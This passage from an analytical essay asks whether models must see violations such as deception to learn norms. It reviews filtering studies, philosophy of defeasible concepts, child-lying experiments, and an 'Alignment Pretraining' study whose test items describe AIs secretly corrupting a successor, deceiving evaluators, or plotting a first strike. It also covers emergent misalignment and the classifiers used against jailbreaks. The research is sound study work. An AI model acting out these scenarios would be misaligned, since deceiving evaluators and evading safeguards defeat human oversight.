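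As a compromise, a developer could mask the owner's lie in the novel and leave the surrounding text unmasked. The model would read the lie and learn to predict the narrator's account of it, but would not be trained to write the lie. Rathi and Radford did not try this with deception. It would require a classifier to find lies in documents, which should be feasible where the document makes clear what the speaker knew.

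Mistakes by that classifier could make filtering much less effective, as happened when Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of their medical labels. Even a small increase in errors mattered when the labels had been good. The researchers found that a developer can compensate by filtering more aggressively and training a larger model, which can learn the harmless subjects from the remaining text. Filtering out medicine this way mainly sacrifices text about biology, but filtering out deception would remove novels, court rulings and consumer warnings, which may be where a model learns to recognise deception.

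### Surgery, assault and consent

Harm has similar near misses. A surgeon opens a patient's abdomen and removes the appendix. If the patient agreed, this is treatment. If the patient was able to decide and refused, the same cut is an assault. If the patient was unconscious and would have died otherwise, the surgeon may operate without consent. If the patient agreed only because the surgeon lied about whether the operation was needed, the agreement does not excuse the cut.

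A close description of the operation might be identical in all four cases. A filter that removed descriptions of people cutting other people would remove both surgical textbooks and the testimony of stabbing victims. If it removed only descriptions of cutting without consent, it would keep many of the textbooks but still remove the testimony, along with the court cases and ethical guidance that explain when consent counts.

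Unlike deception, some kinds of harm require precise knowledge. Few people could work out how to make a nerve agent, and a filter can withhold that knowledge. Filtering is much less useful for teaching a model the difference between an operation and an assault, which depends on who consented to what. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem, noting that attempts to define acceptable behaviour usually leave grey areas that people can exploit, partly because harm depends on context. They avoided the difficulty by using an existing test of biological knowledge as their target.

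### Concepts with exceptions

The rules about surgery have the form "this is allowed if the patient consents, unless...". In his 1949 paper *The Ascription of Responsibility and Rights*, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart argued that some concepts can't be understood without knowing what comes after the "unless". He called such concepts defeasible. An offer and an acceptance normally make a contract, but the contract may fail if one side defrauded or threatened the other. A student who had read only valid contracts would see many offers and acceptances but might never learn that fraud can undo a contract.

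Critics attacked the paper, and Hart later disavowed it. But Loui (1995) reports in *Hart's Critics on Defeasible Concepts and Ascriptivism* that the critics generally found defeasibility its most agreeable part. Much of their criticism concerned a separate claim, that to say someone performed an act is to hold that person responsible for it.

The philosopher J. L. Austin went further and argued that we sometimes understand the normal case mainly through its exceptions. In his 1956 lecture *A Plea for Excuses*, he warned against assuming that the positive word in a pair of opposites must "wear the trousers", or be the dominant one. Someone who steps on a snail without noticing has crushed it inadvertently. "Inadvertently" describes a particular way for an act to go wrong. English has little use for "advertently", and Austin thought this was because the word would suggest that all other acts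 have something in common, which they don't.

Austin made a similar claim about "real". Calling a duck "real" rules out a decoy, a toy or a picture, depending on the situation.

### Whether "honest" gets its meaning from "dishonest"

"Honest" looks like one of Austin's words. An honest mechanic is one who doesn't invent faults or charge for parts that were never fitted. An honest witness and an honest set of accounts avoid different failings. It is hard to say what the three have in common apart from the absence of deceit. We seldom call a remark about the weather honest, because nobody suspected otherwise.

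If this is right, a learner who sees only honest acts may struggle to judge whether an act is honest. Bynoe, in *Austin & 'Reality'*, imagines a magician who hands an audience member a hat and asks whether it is perfectly ordinary. The person turns it over but can't tell, because they have no idea what sort of trick to look for. A model that had never read about deceptive advertising might likewise not know what to look for in Kraft's advertisement. *Vicissitudes of Reality* (2018), which defends Austin's remark about "real", expresses doubt that even knowing a thing's ideal form, in Plato's sense, would give us complete knowledge of the contrasts that "real" depends on.

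The opposing view is that honesty can be defined without mentioning lies or tricks. On a simple version, speakers are honest if they try to give listeners an accurate picture of what they believe. This definition applies equally to the mechanic and the witness. It makes deception the departure from honesty, so a learner who understood belief and communication could work out what deception is.

Bennett (1966), in *‘Real’*, gives this view some support by arguing that Austin confused the reasons for using a word with the conditions that make it true of something. We may say "a real duck" only when somebody might think of a decoy, but the statement is true simply because the thing is a duck. Similarly, we may call a mechanic honest only because other mechanics cheat, yet the description may be true because of how this mechanic treats customers.

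The comparison between "real" and "honest" is not exact. Bennett holds that "real" in such cases adds nothing to the criteria for being a duck, because a decoy isn't a duck. A dishonest answer is still an answer, so "honest" must add something, and defenders of the direct definition have to say what. But Austin accepted that ruling out an opposite is not enough to make a word depend on it. In a passage quoted by The Grice Club (2010), a philosophy blog, he observes that we say "I ate my dinner intentionally" only when someone might think otherwise. He still denies that the meaning of "intentionally" depends on "unintentionally".

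A more serious problem for the simple definition is that it forbids too much. A shopkeeper who doesn't mention a rival's lower price need not be dishonest. Novelists, poker players who bluff, and friends who keep secrets aren't dishonest either. To allow for them, the definition needs exceptions for silence when there is no duty to speak and for false statements that everyone knows are not sincere. It then begins to resemble Hart's concepts, which have a clear core and a list of exceptions.

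The most plausible view may therefore be that a learner can grasp the core of "honest" from permitted examples but also needs to know the exceptions near the boundary. Unlike "advertently", "honest" has enough content of its own for the learner to grasp the core this way. Many of the exceptions are permitted acts that look like violations, such as bluffing at poker or acting in a play. If Austin's account fits "honest" better than this view does, the learner also needs to know the main kinds of deception, though a general description of each might be enough.

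Both accounts are reasons against removing every mention of deception. People mostly call someone honest when they have some reason to question it, so the word would probably become rare in the remaining text. The model would then have fewer chances to learn what honesty is and what it excludes.

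## Whether exposure to violations teaches a learner to commit them

The novels, court rulings and consumer warnings that could teach a learner to recognise a lie also show it how people lie. A parent who reads a child a story about a liar may worry that the child will copy the liar, and a developer may worry that a model will copy the lies in its training data. Psychologists have studied this kind of copying in people since the 1960s.

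### Children who watched an adult attack a doll

In 1961 the psychologist Albert Bandura and colleagues had children watch an adult hit and punch an inflatable doll called Bobo, then observed the children's play. Lumen Learning's *Other Types of Learning* reports that boys made an average of 25.8 physical attacks that copied the adult's after watching a man and 12.4 after watching a woman, while girls averaged 7.2 and 5.5. Children who had watched no adult made very few such attacks.

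In a 1965 experiment, Bandura varied what happened to the attacker. According to a textbook from Texas Wesleyan University, one group of children saw a second adult praise the attacker as a "strong champion" and hand over sweets and soft drinks. Another group saw the second adult call the attacker a bully and spank them with a rolled-up magazine. A third group saw no consequences.

When the children were free to play with the doll, those who had seen the attacker punished were the least aggressive. But Bandura then offered all the children stickers and juice for each of the adult's acts they could reproduce, and the three groups did equally well. According to *Albert Bandura*, a University of Texas at El Paso guide to his work, the obvious interpretation is that every group had learned the attack and that seeing it punished only kept children from performing it.

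Seeing an act marked as a violation can therefore teach someone how to do it while making them less inclined to. That reluctance may not last if their incentives change. Similarly, circuit breaking hid biological knowledge in language models, but a little more training brought it back.

Hitting Bobo is a mild violation, though. The doll is a toy, and some children may have thought the adult was showing them how to play with it. In the second part of the experiment, an adult also invited the children to repeat the attack, which suggested it was now allowed. The results show that children remember an act they have seen punished, but not that they would do it to another child.

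### Signs against theft

Visitors to Petrified Forest National Park in Arizona used to steal more than a ton of petrified wood a month, by the park's estimate. The park told new arrivals about these losses on prominent signs. Cialdini, Demaine and colleagues (2006), in *Managing social norms for persuasive impact*, suspected that such messages backfire. Visitors who read a complaint that many people steal learn that stealing is wrong, but also that it is common, and people often take what others do as a guide.

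The researchers put 20 pieces of wood along each of three paths for two hours at a time and counted how many disappeared. They rotated four signs among the paths over five weeks, during which 2,655 people visited.

| Message | Picture | Wood taken |
|---|---|---|
| Please don't remove the wood | One visitor stealing, with a red bar across the hand | 1.67% |
| Please leave the wood | One visitor admiring and photographing wood | 5.33% |
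| Many past visitors have removed wood | Three visitors taking wood | 7.92% |
| The vast majority of past visitors have left the wood | Three visitors admiring and photographing wood | 5.00% |

Two of the signs showed theft, and they had the best and worst results. The best sign showed a single theft, crossed out to mark it clearly as a violation. It worked significantly better than the sign that made the same request in positive terms and pictured permitted behaviour. The worst sign mentioned that theft had changed the forest, but its main message was that many people steal.

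It is less clear that news of past theft increased theft. The third sign did significantly worse than the other three combined, but not significantly worse than the fourth, its closest counterpart. The 2006 experiment also had no period without a sign, so it can't confirm the claim in a Macmillan textbook caption that visitors took more wood with such a sign than with none.

The percentages also represent small numbers of stolen pieces (5, 16, 19 and 15), and the statistical tests treated each piece as a separate case. If one family took four pieces, that would count as four thefts, so the evidence is somewhat weaker than the tests suggest.

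The distinction between what people do and what they approve of also matters for language models. If the pretraining text contains a thousand fraudulent letters to investors and one article condemning them, a model can learn both that people disapprove of fraud and that such letters are often fraudulent. Adding more articles condemning fraud would not by itself correct what the model learned about how common it is in these letters.

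### Children who were lied to

An adult's lie to a child is closer to a bare violation, since nobody condemns it. In *Follow the liar*, Hays and Carver (2014) tested whether such a lie makes children less honest. The New Republic's *Lying to Your Kids—Even for Good Reasons—Will Turn Them Into Liars* reports that they randomly assigned 186 children to two groups. An experimenter told one group a lie about candy. Each child was later tempted to peek at a forbidden toy and then had a chance to admit it or lie.

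UC San Diego's *Lied-to Children More Likely to Cheat and Lie* reports that, among children aged five to seven who had not been lied to, about 60% peeked, and about 60% of those who peeked lied about it. Among those who had been lied to, nearly 80% peeked, and nearly 90% of those who peeked lied about it. Roughly 36% of the first group therefore both peeked and lied, compared with about 70% of the second.

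The children may have been imitating the experimenter, but they may also have decided that they didn't owe the truth to a liar. Carver suggested a third possibility to Science News, that the children concluded they were in a place where everybody lies. If either of the last two explanations is right, the children learned something about one adult or one laboratory, and might have been as honest as ever at home.

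The lie made no difference to preschool children. They may not have recognised it as a lie, or may have thought the experimenter had made a mistake. If so, the older children were affected partly because they were better at recognising violations.

### Stories about lying and honesty

*Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (Lee, Talwar and colleagues, 2014) compared three stories that parents have long used to teach honesty, in a study of 268 Canadian children aged three to seven. An experimenter told each child not to peek at a toy, then left the child alone with it for a minute. When she returned, she read the child a story and then asked whether the child had peeked. Hidden cameras recorded 198 of the children peeking.

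In "Pinocchio", the puppet's nose grows when he lies. In "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", the villagers stop believing a boy who lies, and a wolf eats him. Neither story significantly reduced lying compared with "The Tortoise and the Hare", a control story unrelated to honesty. Lying did fall after children heard the legend in which young George Washington admits to cutting down a cherry tree and his father praises him for telling the truth. The odds that a child who had peeked would lie were about a third of what they were after the control story.

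To find out why, the researchers gave another 60 children a version in which George lies, his father finds out, and George loses his axe. The benefit disappeared. Lee and colleagues conclude that praising honesty may work better than warning against dishonesty.

The second experiment supports this less strongly than it seems to. The researchers compared the new version with the control story but did not report comparing it directly with the original legend, so the effects of the two versions may not differ reliably. The procedure may also be flawed. Before asking about the toy, the experimenter told children who had heard the original legend to be like George Washington and tell the truth. Lee and colleagues describe the rest of the procedure as identical in the second experiment. If it included this request, the experimenter asked children who heard the new version to be like a boy who had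 just lied.

The original story reduced lying by about 18%, an effect Lee and colleagues call modest. They tested the children immediately afterwards and never tried the story without also asking the children to be like its hero.

None of the stories about liars significantly increased lying. The liars in these stories suffer for lying, whereas the experimenter who lied about candy did not. The studies used different children and methods, so they don't prove that punishment explains the difference in results, but Bandura's results also suggest that it does.

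The results from the park and the stories seem to support opposite advice. In the park, forbidding theft worked better than asking for good behaviour, while only a story about good behaviour made children more honest. One difference is that the best sign told visitors exactly what not to do just before they could do it. The children heard their story after they had already peeked, when they needed a reason to admit it, and only the original legend showed someone admitting a misdeed and being glad to have admitted it.

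### Giving models stories about AI misconduct

*Alignment Pretraining* describes a more controlled test with language models. Web text contains many accounts of AI systems that deceive or attack people, from stories about the computer HAL 9000 to technical papers on AI risk. The researchers suspected that a model trained on these accounts learns to predict that AI systems behave badly, and so behaves badly itself when told that it is an AI.

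They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained from scratch on about 550 billion tokens. They trained one on ordinary web text and another on web text from which a keyword filter had removed most text about AI. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which an AI faced a difficult choice. The AI behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's. The documents included news articles, lectures, research papers and science fiction.

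The test had 4,174 questions, each with two possible answers. In one question, the model is an AI designing its own successor. It can make the successor adopt its developers' goals, or secretly make it loyal to the model's own values while evaluators believe otherwise. The researchers asked each question in eight formats, with the answers in both orders.

They had created synthetic documents about situations like those in 2,671 of the questions. The remaining 1,503 came from a textbook on AI safety and had no matching documents, so these questions tested whether the lessons carried over to other situations. The table shows how often each base model chose misconduct.

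| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary text plus misconduct documents | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus good-conduct documents | 9% | 6% |

The misconduct documents made the model choose misconduct more often, but only by six points, and not at all on the held-out questions. A model that guessed at random would choose misconduct half the time, so even a score of 51% doesn't show a general preference for it.

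Timing made a large difference. When the researchers added misconduct documents only in the last 50 billion tokens of training, the model chose misconduct 67% of the time on the matched questions and 60% on the held-out ones. Adding them in a short extra stage at the end raised the figures to about 74% and 68%. These models had clearly learned misconduct from text, and it carried over to situations they had not read about.

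Training on good-conduct documents cut misconduct by 36 points on the matched questions, compared with 14 for filtering, even though the training data still included all the web's stories about computers that kill people.

The filtering result is also hard to interpret because the filter removed more than misconduct. For example, it removed any document that mentioned OpenAI or large language models, and any that combined a word such as "robot" with one such as "dangerous". The filtered model therefore learned little about AI of any kind. In a personality test, it gave more answers typical of narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism than the ordinary model did. The researchers think its answers were closer to chance because it had not learned well how an AI should behave.

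### Misconduct that the AI considers and rejects

The documents about good conduct also describe a good deal of misconduct. The researchers asked for an explanation of what the AI did, why, and why it would not take the other course. In one document, an AI that checks computer code finds a security flaw, and reporting it will lead to an audit of the AI's own work. The document explains that passing the code as safe would be a form of deception, and the AI reports the flaw. In a science fiction passage, an AI that has escaped human control works out how to strike first against its creators, then decides against it.

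These are marked violations, since each document describes the misconduct and gives reasons against it. The misconduct documents followed the same instructions with the two actions swapped, so they also describe good conduct and explain why the AI rejected it. Both sets therefore cover much the same acts. They differ in which act the AI chooses and which one the document defends, and this difference was enough to produce scores of 51% and 9%.

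So mentioning misconduct does not in itself teach a model to commit it. The experiment can't show whether including the rejected misconduct helped, because the researchers did not train a model on documents about the same situations with the bad option left out.

In their closest attempt, they rewrote old novels to include a kindly AI, such as a steadfast companion for Huckleberry Finn, and wrote new stories about another virtuous character. Models trained on these stories did much worse on the test than models trained on the good-conduct documents. This might be because the stories rarely showed the AI resisting a temptation like those in the test. But it might also be because they contained a lot of plot and scenery, or because they were mostly about ordinary life.

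The researchers also combined filtering with good-conduct documents. The resulting base model chose misconduct 4% of the time on both sets of questions, compared with 9% and 6% for good-conduct documents alone. This combination does not test learning without violations either, because the documents put descriptions of misconduct back into the filtered data.

### After post-training

The researchers then gave all the models the same post-training, with about two million example conversations followed by preference training. The next table shows how often the finished models chose misconduct when told they were helpful, honest and harmless AI assistants.

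| Pretraining data | Questions with matching documents | Held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| Text about AI removed | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Misconduct documents throughout | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Misconduct documents only in the last 50 billion tokens | 42.3% | 38.0% |
| Good-conduct documents throughout | 9.3% | 7.1% |
| Text about AI removed, good-conduct documents throughout | 7.3% | 5.9% |

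Filtering still helped a little, and good-conduct documents helped much more. Adding filtering to the documents now made very little difference. When the prompt included no description of the model's role, the combination did slightly worse than the documents alone on both sets of questions.

The model trained on misconduct documents throughout pretraining was the worst of the four main base models, but after post-training it surprisingly did better than both the ordinary model and the filtered one. The researchers suggest that early exposure made the bad behaviour easier for post-training to remove, as Li and colleagues had argued about toxicity.

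There are reasons to doubt this. The safety examples in the post-training data mostly concerned dangerous requests and toxic language rather than AI systems that deceive their developers, so they did not target the behaviour being tested. The model trained on misconduct documents only late in pretraining ended up worse than the ordinary one. Perhaps the timing mattered, but this model's training data also included only about a tenth as many misconduct documents. Even before post-training, the early-exposure model's rate of misconduct fell sharply near the start of the last 50 billion tokens, although misconduct documents still appeared in its training data at the same rate. The researchers have no clear explanation for the drop.

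A single unusual training run could produce a pattern like this. The researchers trained each model only once, at a cost of about $35,000. Their reported margins of error, mostly one or two points, measure how much the answers varied with question format, not how much results might vary between training runs. The fall from 45% to 9% is probably too large to be an accident, particularly since good-conduct documents worked at every stage the researchers tried. The 12.6-point gap is less certain because it is smaller and in an unexpected direction.

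The good-conduct lessons lasted when the researchers trained the finished models further on multiple-choice questions and Python code. The lessons also slightly lowered the models' average scores on seven tests of general ability, by two to four points.

### What a choice between two answers can show

Choosing the better of two answers is much easier than behaving well over a long task, and models of this size can't carry out most of the schemes in the questions. A model might pick the honest answer and still hide a mistake during a real task. Reblitz-Richardson found this kind of gap between what models judged right and what they chose under pressure.

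The questions measure more than memory of the documents, because the good-conduct lessons carried over to questions from the textbook. But Claude Opus 4.5 wrote both sets of questions in the same style, and the good answers may share a recognisable tone. To check that the answers were clear, the researchers gave the questions to GPT-5.2, which chose misconduct less than 1% of the time as a helpful assistant and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would.

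GPT-5.2 could evidently recognise misconduct and choose the good or bad answer on request. The researchers did not ask the small models to identify the bad answer, so the experiment does not show whether filtering weakened their ability to recognise misconduct or whether the misconduct documents improved it.

### When bad advice in one subject spreads to others

In the experiments so far, models read about somebody else's misconduct. A model can also learn from examples in which the assistant itself misbehaves, and these have much broader effects. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to many unrelated questions, which they called emergent misalignment.

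*Alignment Pretraining* tested whether good-conduct documents protect against this. It fine-tuned each of the four main models on three sets of harmful answers to innocent questions: bad medical advice, risky financial advice, and encouragement to take dangerous risks in extreme sports. Another model graded the results, counting an answer only if it was both coherent and badly misaligned.

All four models became broadly misaligned, and none was consistently more resistant than the others. After training on risky financial advice, the model already trained on good-conduct documents recommended "absolute censorship" when asked what it would do as ruler of the world. After training on bad medical advice, the filtered model answered a question about gender roles with the claim that men should hold most decision-making power.

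This is the opposite of what the size principle predicts. If every example is bad medical advice, the narrow lesson "give bad medical advice" fits at least as well as "be a bad adviser", and each new example should favour it. A leading explanation is that pretraining gives models strong expectations about how different kinds of people behave. Someone who calmly gives dangerous advice to a sick person is probably careless or malicious about other things too. Fine-tuning may therefore teach the model to play that sort of character, including the rest of the character's behaviour.

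The explanation fits another result from Betley and colleagues. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a computer security class, the broad misconduct did not appear. The assistant wrote the same kind of code, but a helpful teacher might write it too, so it was not evidence of bad character. Inoculation prompting probably works partly for the same reason.

It also suggests why filtering gave no protection. The filter removed HAL 9000 and most other accounts of bad AI systems but left many swindlers, quacks and tyrants in the data, and a model can learn a bad character from people as well as from machines. Removing the people too would mean removing most of history and fiction. The failure of the good-conduct documents is harder to explain. They had taught the model to expect good behaviour from an AI, yet a fairly small set of bad answers in the assistant's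 own voice overcame that expectation.

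## What the training of harm and deception classifiers shows

A classifier that screens letters for fraud only has to recognize it, so its developers can train it on thousands of fraudulent letters without the worry they might have with a language model, that it will learn to commit fraud. Because recognition is its only task, the examples it needs are good evidence of what recognition requires.

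Most developers train classifiers on labeled examples of both permitted text and violations. Some use permitted text alone, and others add unrelated text to it for contrast.

### Permitted text alone

Suppose a regulator has 1,000 honest letters to investors and no fraudulent ones. A program can convert each letter into a list of numbers called an embedding, which is like a point on a map where letters with similar meanings lie close together. The program then flags any new letter that lies too far from the honest ones. Researchers call this one-class detection, because all the training examples belong to one class.

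Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026), in *Trust The Typical*, built a detector of this kind called T3, which screens text for harm. They gave it about 40,000 harmless requests to AI assistants. T3 places each new text on three such maps and takes several measurements. One of them checks whether the text lies inside the region that harmless requests occupy. If $x_i$ is a harmless example and $r_i$ is the distance to its $k$-th nearest harmless neighbour, a new text $y$ is inside the region when

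$$\lVert y - x_i \rVert \le r_i$$

for at least one $i$. T3 then compares all the measurements with those typical of harmless requests.

The table compares one version of T3 with DuoGuard, a classifier trained on harmful examples too. Each score is how often the classifier ranks a harmful text above a harmless one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Source of the harmful text | T3 | DuoGuard |
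|---|---|---|
| OffensEval (offensive tweets) | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Davidson (hateful tweets) | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| AdvBench (harmful instructions) | 0.96 | 0.82 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| BeaverTails (harmful conversations) | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| XSTest (harmful questions in everyday words) | 0.58 | 0.84 |

When set to catch 95% of offensive tweets, T3 wrongly flagged only 2% of harmless texts, compared with 52% for Perspective, the toxicity classifier that Longpre and colleagues used as a filter. But T3 did little better than chance on XSTest, because harmful questions in everyday words lie among the harmless ones on the map.

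The tweets may also have been easy to detect because the harmless texts in this test were instructions to AI assistants. A detector could get a high score by distinguishing tweets from instructions, without detecting harm.

*TAD-Bench* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used the same two collections of tweets but mixed the hateful or offensive ones with other tweets from the same collection. Its detectors had to find the unusual texts without labels. About 3% of the texts were violations, so the detectors were not quite learning from permitted examples alone. *TAD-Bench* tested eight kinds of embedding with eight detection methods, and the best scores were only 0.64 for hate speech and 0.56 for offensive language. The second figure is rough because it depends on just 21 offensive tweets. T3 is also a more elaborate detector, but the gap between its scores and these is so large that the difference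 in harmless text probably explains much of it.

The same methods scored up to 0.96 on email spam, which was full of garbled spellings and odd links. They scored 0.95 on false claims about COVID-19, but at best 0.79 on LIAR2, a collection of factual claims that are harder to check. Cao and colleagues suggest that the COVID-19 claims differed from real news in style, while judging the LIAR2 claims may require outside knowledge. Kraft's advertisement for cheese slices would be hard for such a detector to catch because it read much like any other advertisement.

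Ganguly and colleagues found a similar limit when safe and harmful text came from one source. They used pairs of chatbot replies in which people had chosen one and rejected the other, and treated the chosen replies as safe. T3 and every other method they tried did no better than chance at telling the two apart. They blame the data, since many of the "safe" replies contained profanity and some rejected replies may have been unhelpful rather than harmful. They conclude that T3 works only when safe and harmful text occupy regions that don't overlap.

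One-class detection in effect applies the closure rule that anything atypical is forbidden. It tends to flag a harmless letter to investors written in verse and to pass a fraudulent one copied closely from an honest firm's letter.

### Adding unrelated text

A model that has seen only one kind of example can also misjudge plainly different ones. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, observed that image models trained on photographs of animals and vehicles sometimes assigned higher probability to pictures of house numbers than to the photographs themselves.

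Their remedy, outlier exposure, trains the detector to tell its usual examples apart from a large, varied set of outliers, which need not resemble those it will later have to catch. In their experiments, this significantly improved the detection of new kinds of outlier in both images and text.

For the regulator, the outliers might be recipes, football reports and song lyrics. They would teach the detector to distinguish a letter to investors from a recipe, but not an honest letter from a fraudulent one. Unrelated text works best for detecting things that are far from anything permitted, and many violations of "do not deceive" closely resemble permitted text.

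Later researchers have therefore made the outliers more relevant. *Out-of-Distribution Detection using Synthetic Data Generation* (2025) used outliers written by language models to train detectors of toxic and harmful text. Ganguly and colleagues object that this requires someone to anticipate the threats. Once the outliers are themselves harmful, the method also differs little from training on labelled violations.

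### Near misses on both sides

"How do I get into my locked car?" is a harmless question that sounds suspicious. "How do I get into my neighbour's locked car?" is probably a request for help with a crime, though its wording is almost as innocent. A classifier trained only on clear cases, such as questions about burglary and questions about baking, could sort them by vocabulary. To distinguish the two car questions, it has to take into account whose car it is and whether the owner agrees.

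Training a classifier on violations that look innocent should help it catch more harms, while training it on permitted text that looks harmful should reduce false alarms. Patrick Winston's program for learning about arches needed similar near misses for much the same reason.

However, near misses can't replace ordinary examples. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) describes training a guard, a classifier that screens requests, on three versions of each of 450 harmful requests. In one variant, all the harmless examples came from 450 safe requests that contained a word associated with harm. That guard gave 7% to 11% of ordinary requests a score close to 1, the maximum.

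This also made the guard miss harmful requests. To keep it from flagging so many ordinary users, the researchers had to raise the score needed for a flag to 0.9995. At that threshold, it caught only 40% of harmful requests in the main test and 18% of those from outside collections. Adding ordinary harmless requests to the training data restored its performance. Increasing the number of safe requests with harm words from 450 to 1,500 did not help further.

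The ordinary examples also had to resemble real use. In an earlier round, the researchers took them from a different collection than the one they used to set the threshold. Every variant trained this way needed a threshold above 0.99, and one did worse than the guard had before this training.

### Learning from wrong answers that are nearly right

Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, measured the value of near misses for language models more directly, using school science questions. They trained one copy of a model on right answers and another on wrong ones. To choose between possible answers $a$ to a question $q$, they calculated

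$$\text{score}(a) = \log p_{+}(a \mid q) - \log p_{-}(a \mid q),$$

where $p_{+}$ comes from the copy trained on right answers and $p_{-}$ from the copy trained on wrong ones.

One question was what a flower can become, and the right answer is "a fruit". Suppose the first copy gives "a leaf" a probability of 0.30 and "a fruit" 0.25, so on its own it would answer wrongly. If the second copy gives "a leaf" 0.35 and "a fruit" 0.10, "a fruit" gets the higher score, because 0.25/0.10 is larger than 0.30/0.35.

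The original model, Mistral 7B, answered 60% of the questions correctly. Training on 6,615 right answers raised this to 66%, and adding the copy trained on wrong answers raised it to 81%. Most of the gain came from a few hundred examples. Doubling the wrong answers from 64 to 128 added nearly 15 percentage points, while doubling the right answers typically added less than one.

The model learned most from plausible wrong answers. The other options for the same question helped most, followed by wrong answers to other science questions, then text from an unrelated test. But even the unrelated text brought accuracy to about 70%, so plausibility accounts for only part of the gain.

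Training on right answers made them more probable but hardly reduced the probability of plausible wrong ones, a weakness that training on wrong answers corrected. This resembles the problem of a norm that is too broad, since the right answers did not directly show the model which tempting alternatives to exclude.

Hamdan and Yuret note that wrong answers to a few hundred questions can't have taught the model much science. They infer that the model already knew the right answers to many test questions from pretraining, and that training on wrong answers helped it tell the right ones from plausible alternatives. The experiment therefore shows how efficiently near misses can bring out knowledge a model already has, but not whether they could supply knowledge it lacks. It also tested facts rather than norms. In addition, the two copies together can rank answers but can't easily write them.

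### Classifiers built from written rules

Developers can train a classifier without collecting real violations. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic generated training examples from a list of written rules, which it calls a constitution. The classifiers screen a language model's inputs and outputs, mainly to stop it from helping people make weapons.

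The rules define both harmful and harmless categories. In the chemical weapons example, the harmful categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the harmless ones include listing common medications, explaining the properties of household chemicals and explaining high-school chemistry. A language model without the usual training to refuse then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless replies. To add variety, the researchers translate and paraphrase the examples. They also add many ordinary harmless requests and replies, which is consistent with the results of the experiment on safety monitors.

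Sharma and colleagues report that specifying what is permitted is essential for limiting unnecessary refusals. The permitted categories produce harmless examples that resemble prohibited ones, such as a homework question about household chemicals that shares much of its vocabulary with a dangerous request. In automated tests, a model with classifiers refused more than 95% of attempts to get around its safeguards, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The classifiers increased refusals of real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation needed to run the model by 23.7%.

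*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) kept the same method of generating data but changed how the classifiers work. The new system reads each reply together with the conversation that led to it. A probe first checks every exchange using activations that the model has already computed, and only suspicious exchanges go to a classifier that needs more compute. The system flagged 0.05% of real traffic and used less than a fortieth of the compute of an earlier version that ran the more demanding classifier on every exchange. In over 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a single method that got answers to all eight dangerous test questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would give.

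A classifier can recognise many violations after seeing only artificial ones. A language model wrote these examples to fit written rules, but their content had to come from what the model had already learned about violations, presumably from text written by people.

Artificial violations can also be too uniform. Pletenev, Moskovskiy and Panchenko (2025), in *‹think› So let's replace this phrase with insult... ‹/think›*, trained models to turn rude text into polite text. Models trained on machine-written rudeness did up to 30% worse than those trained on human examples, because the machine-written text repeated a small set of insults. *ToxiGAN* (2026), however, suggests that artificial examples can be as effective as real labelled ones when real ones are scarce, provided that the method guides what the language model writes.

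### A deception detector built from contrasting pairs

Natarajan and colleagues trained their general deception probe on a kind of near miss, in which the same statement appears once under an instruction to be honest and once under an instruction to deceive. Because the statement was the same in both cases, the probe could not succeed by learning which topics or words liars prefer.

Yet the probe did worse than guessing on lies told under pressure. The two examples in each training pair differed in whether someone had told the model to deceive. The probe may have learned to detect that instruction, which a model lying to meet a target or avoid a penalty may not have received.

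A near miss marks only one point on the boundary between honesty and deception, and there are many ways to cross that boundary. A deception detector may therefore need contrasting examples of forgery, evasion, partial truth and other kinds of deception. The probe aimed at dishonesty under pressure scored better, though still modestly, which gives this some support.

### The filters have seen what they remove

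The filters that keep violations out of pretraining data are classifiers too, and their developers train them on violations. Maini and colleagues trained a safety filter on 10,000 web pages that GPT-4 had labelled. For a stronger version, they combined 30,000 mostly safe web pages with 9,000 toxic texts from 4chan, ToxiGen and a collection of online comments. Because harmful pages were rare, they weighted errors on them more heavily in training, up to 100 times as much in the larger models.

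O'Brien and colleagues trained their filter on 67,517 documents about the biology they wanted to remove and 130,667 others. Many documents in the first group were scientific papers that a language model had rewritten as lectures, exams and articles, so that the filter would also recognise the subject outside scientific prose. The second group contained many near misses, including 59,041 general biology papers and tens of thousands of web pages that a keyword list had flagged but a language model judged to be about something else.

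Permitted text that looks harmful still causes many errors. When Maini and colleagues tested language models as raters, one gave a cheerful article about robotic sunglasses a harm score of 4 out of 5, citing self-harm and radiation exposure. The article opened with a joke about the Earth's destruction in "a merciful ball of fire".

Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, tried to reduce such errors by giving permitted text on harmful subjects its own label. They call a page "toxic" if it promotes harm and "topical" if it discusses harm without promoting it, such as an article on suicide prevention. In C4 and FineWeb, two widely used collections of web text, topical pages outnumbered toxic ones by about three to one, so a filter that confused the two would remove far more pages that discuss harm than pages that promote it.

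Their filter was trained on 253,000 pages labelled by GPT-4o. Of the pages it flagged as toxic, 88% were toxic, and it found 81% of all toxic pages. For hate and violence, the first figure fell to 59% and the second to 44%. Most false alarms were pages that reported hateful statements or violent acts without endorsing them. GPT-4o made this mistake too, so the filter probably learned some of its errors from GPT-4o's labels.

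Filtering violations out of one model's training data therefore means training another model on them. In these cases, the filter learned from labelled examples, and the language models that labelled them had also been trained on text about violations. This is compatible with the argument that a system must see violations to recognise them, but that system need not be the one that responds to users. A company could run a model trained on little material about fraud behind a classifier trained on thousands of examples of it. This would not work for an open-weight model, which users can run without the classifier.

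### What the classifiers already knew

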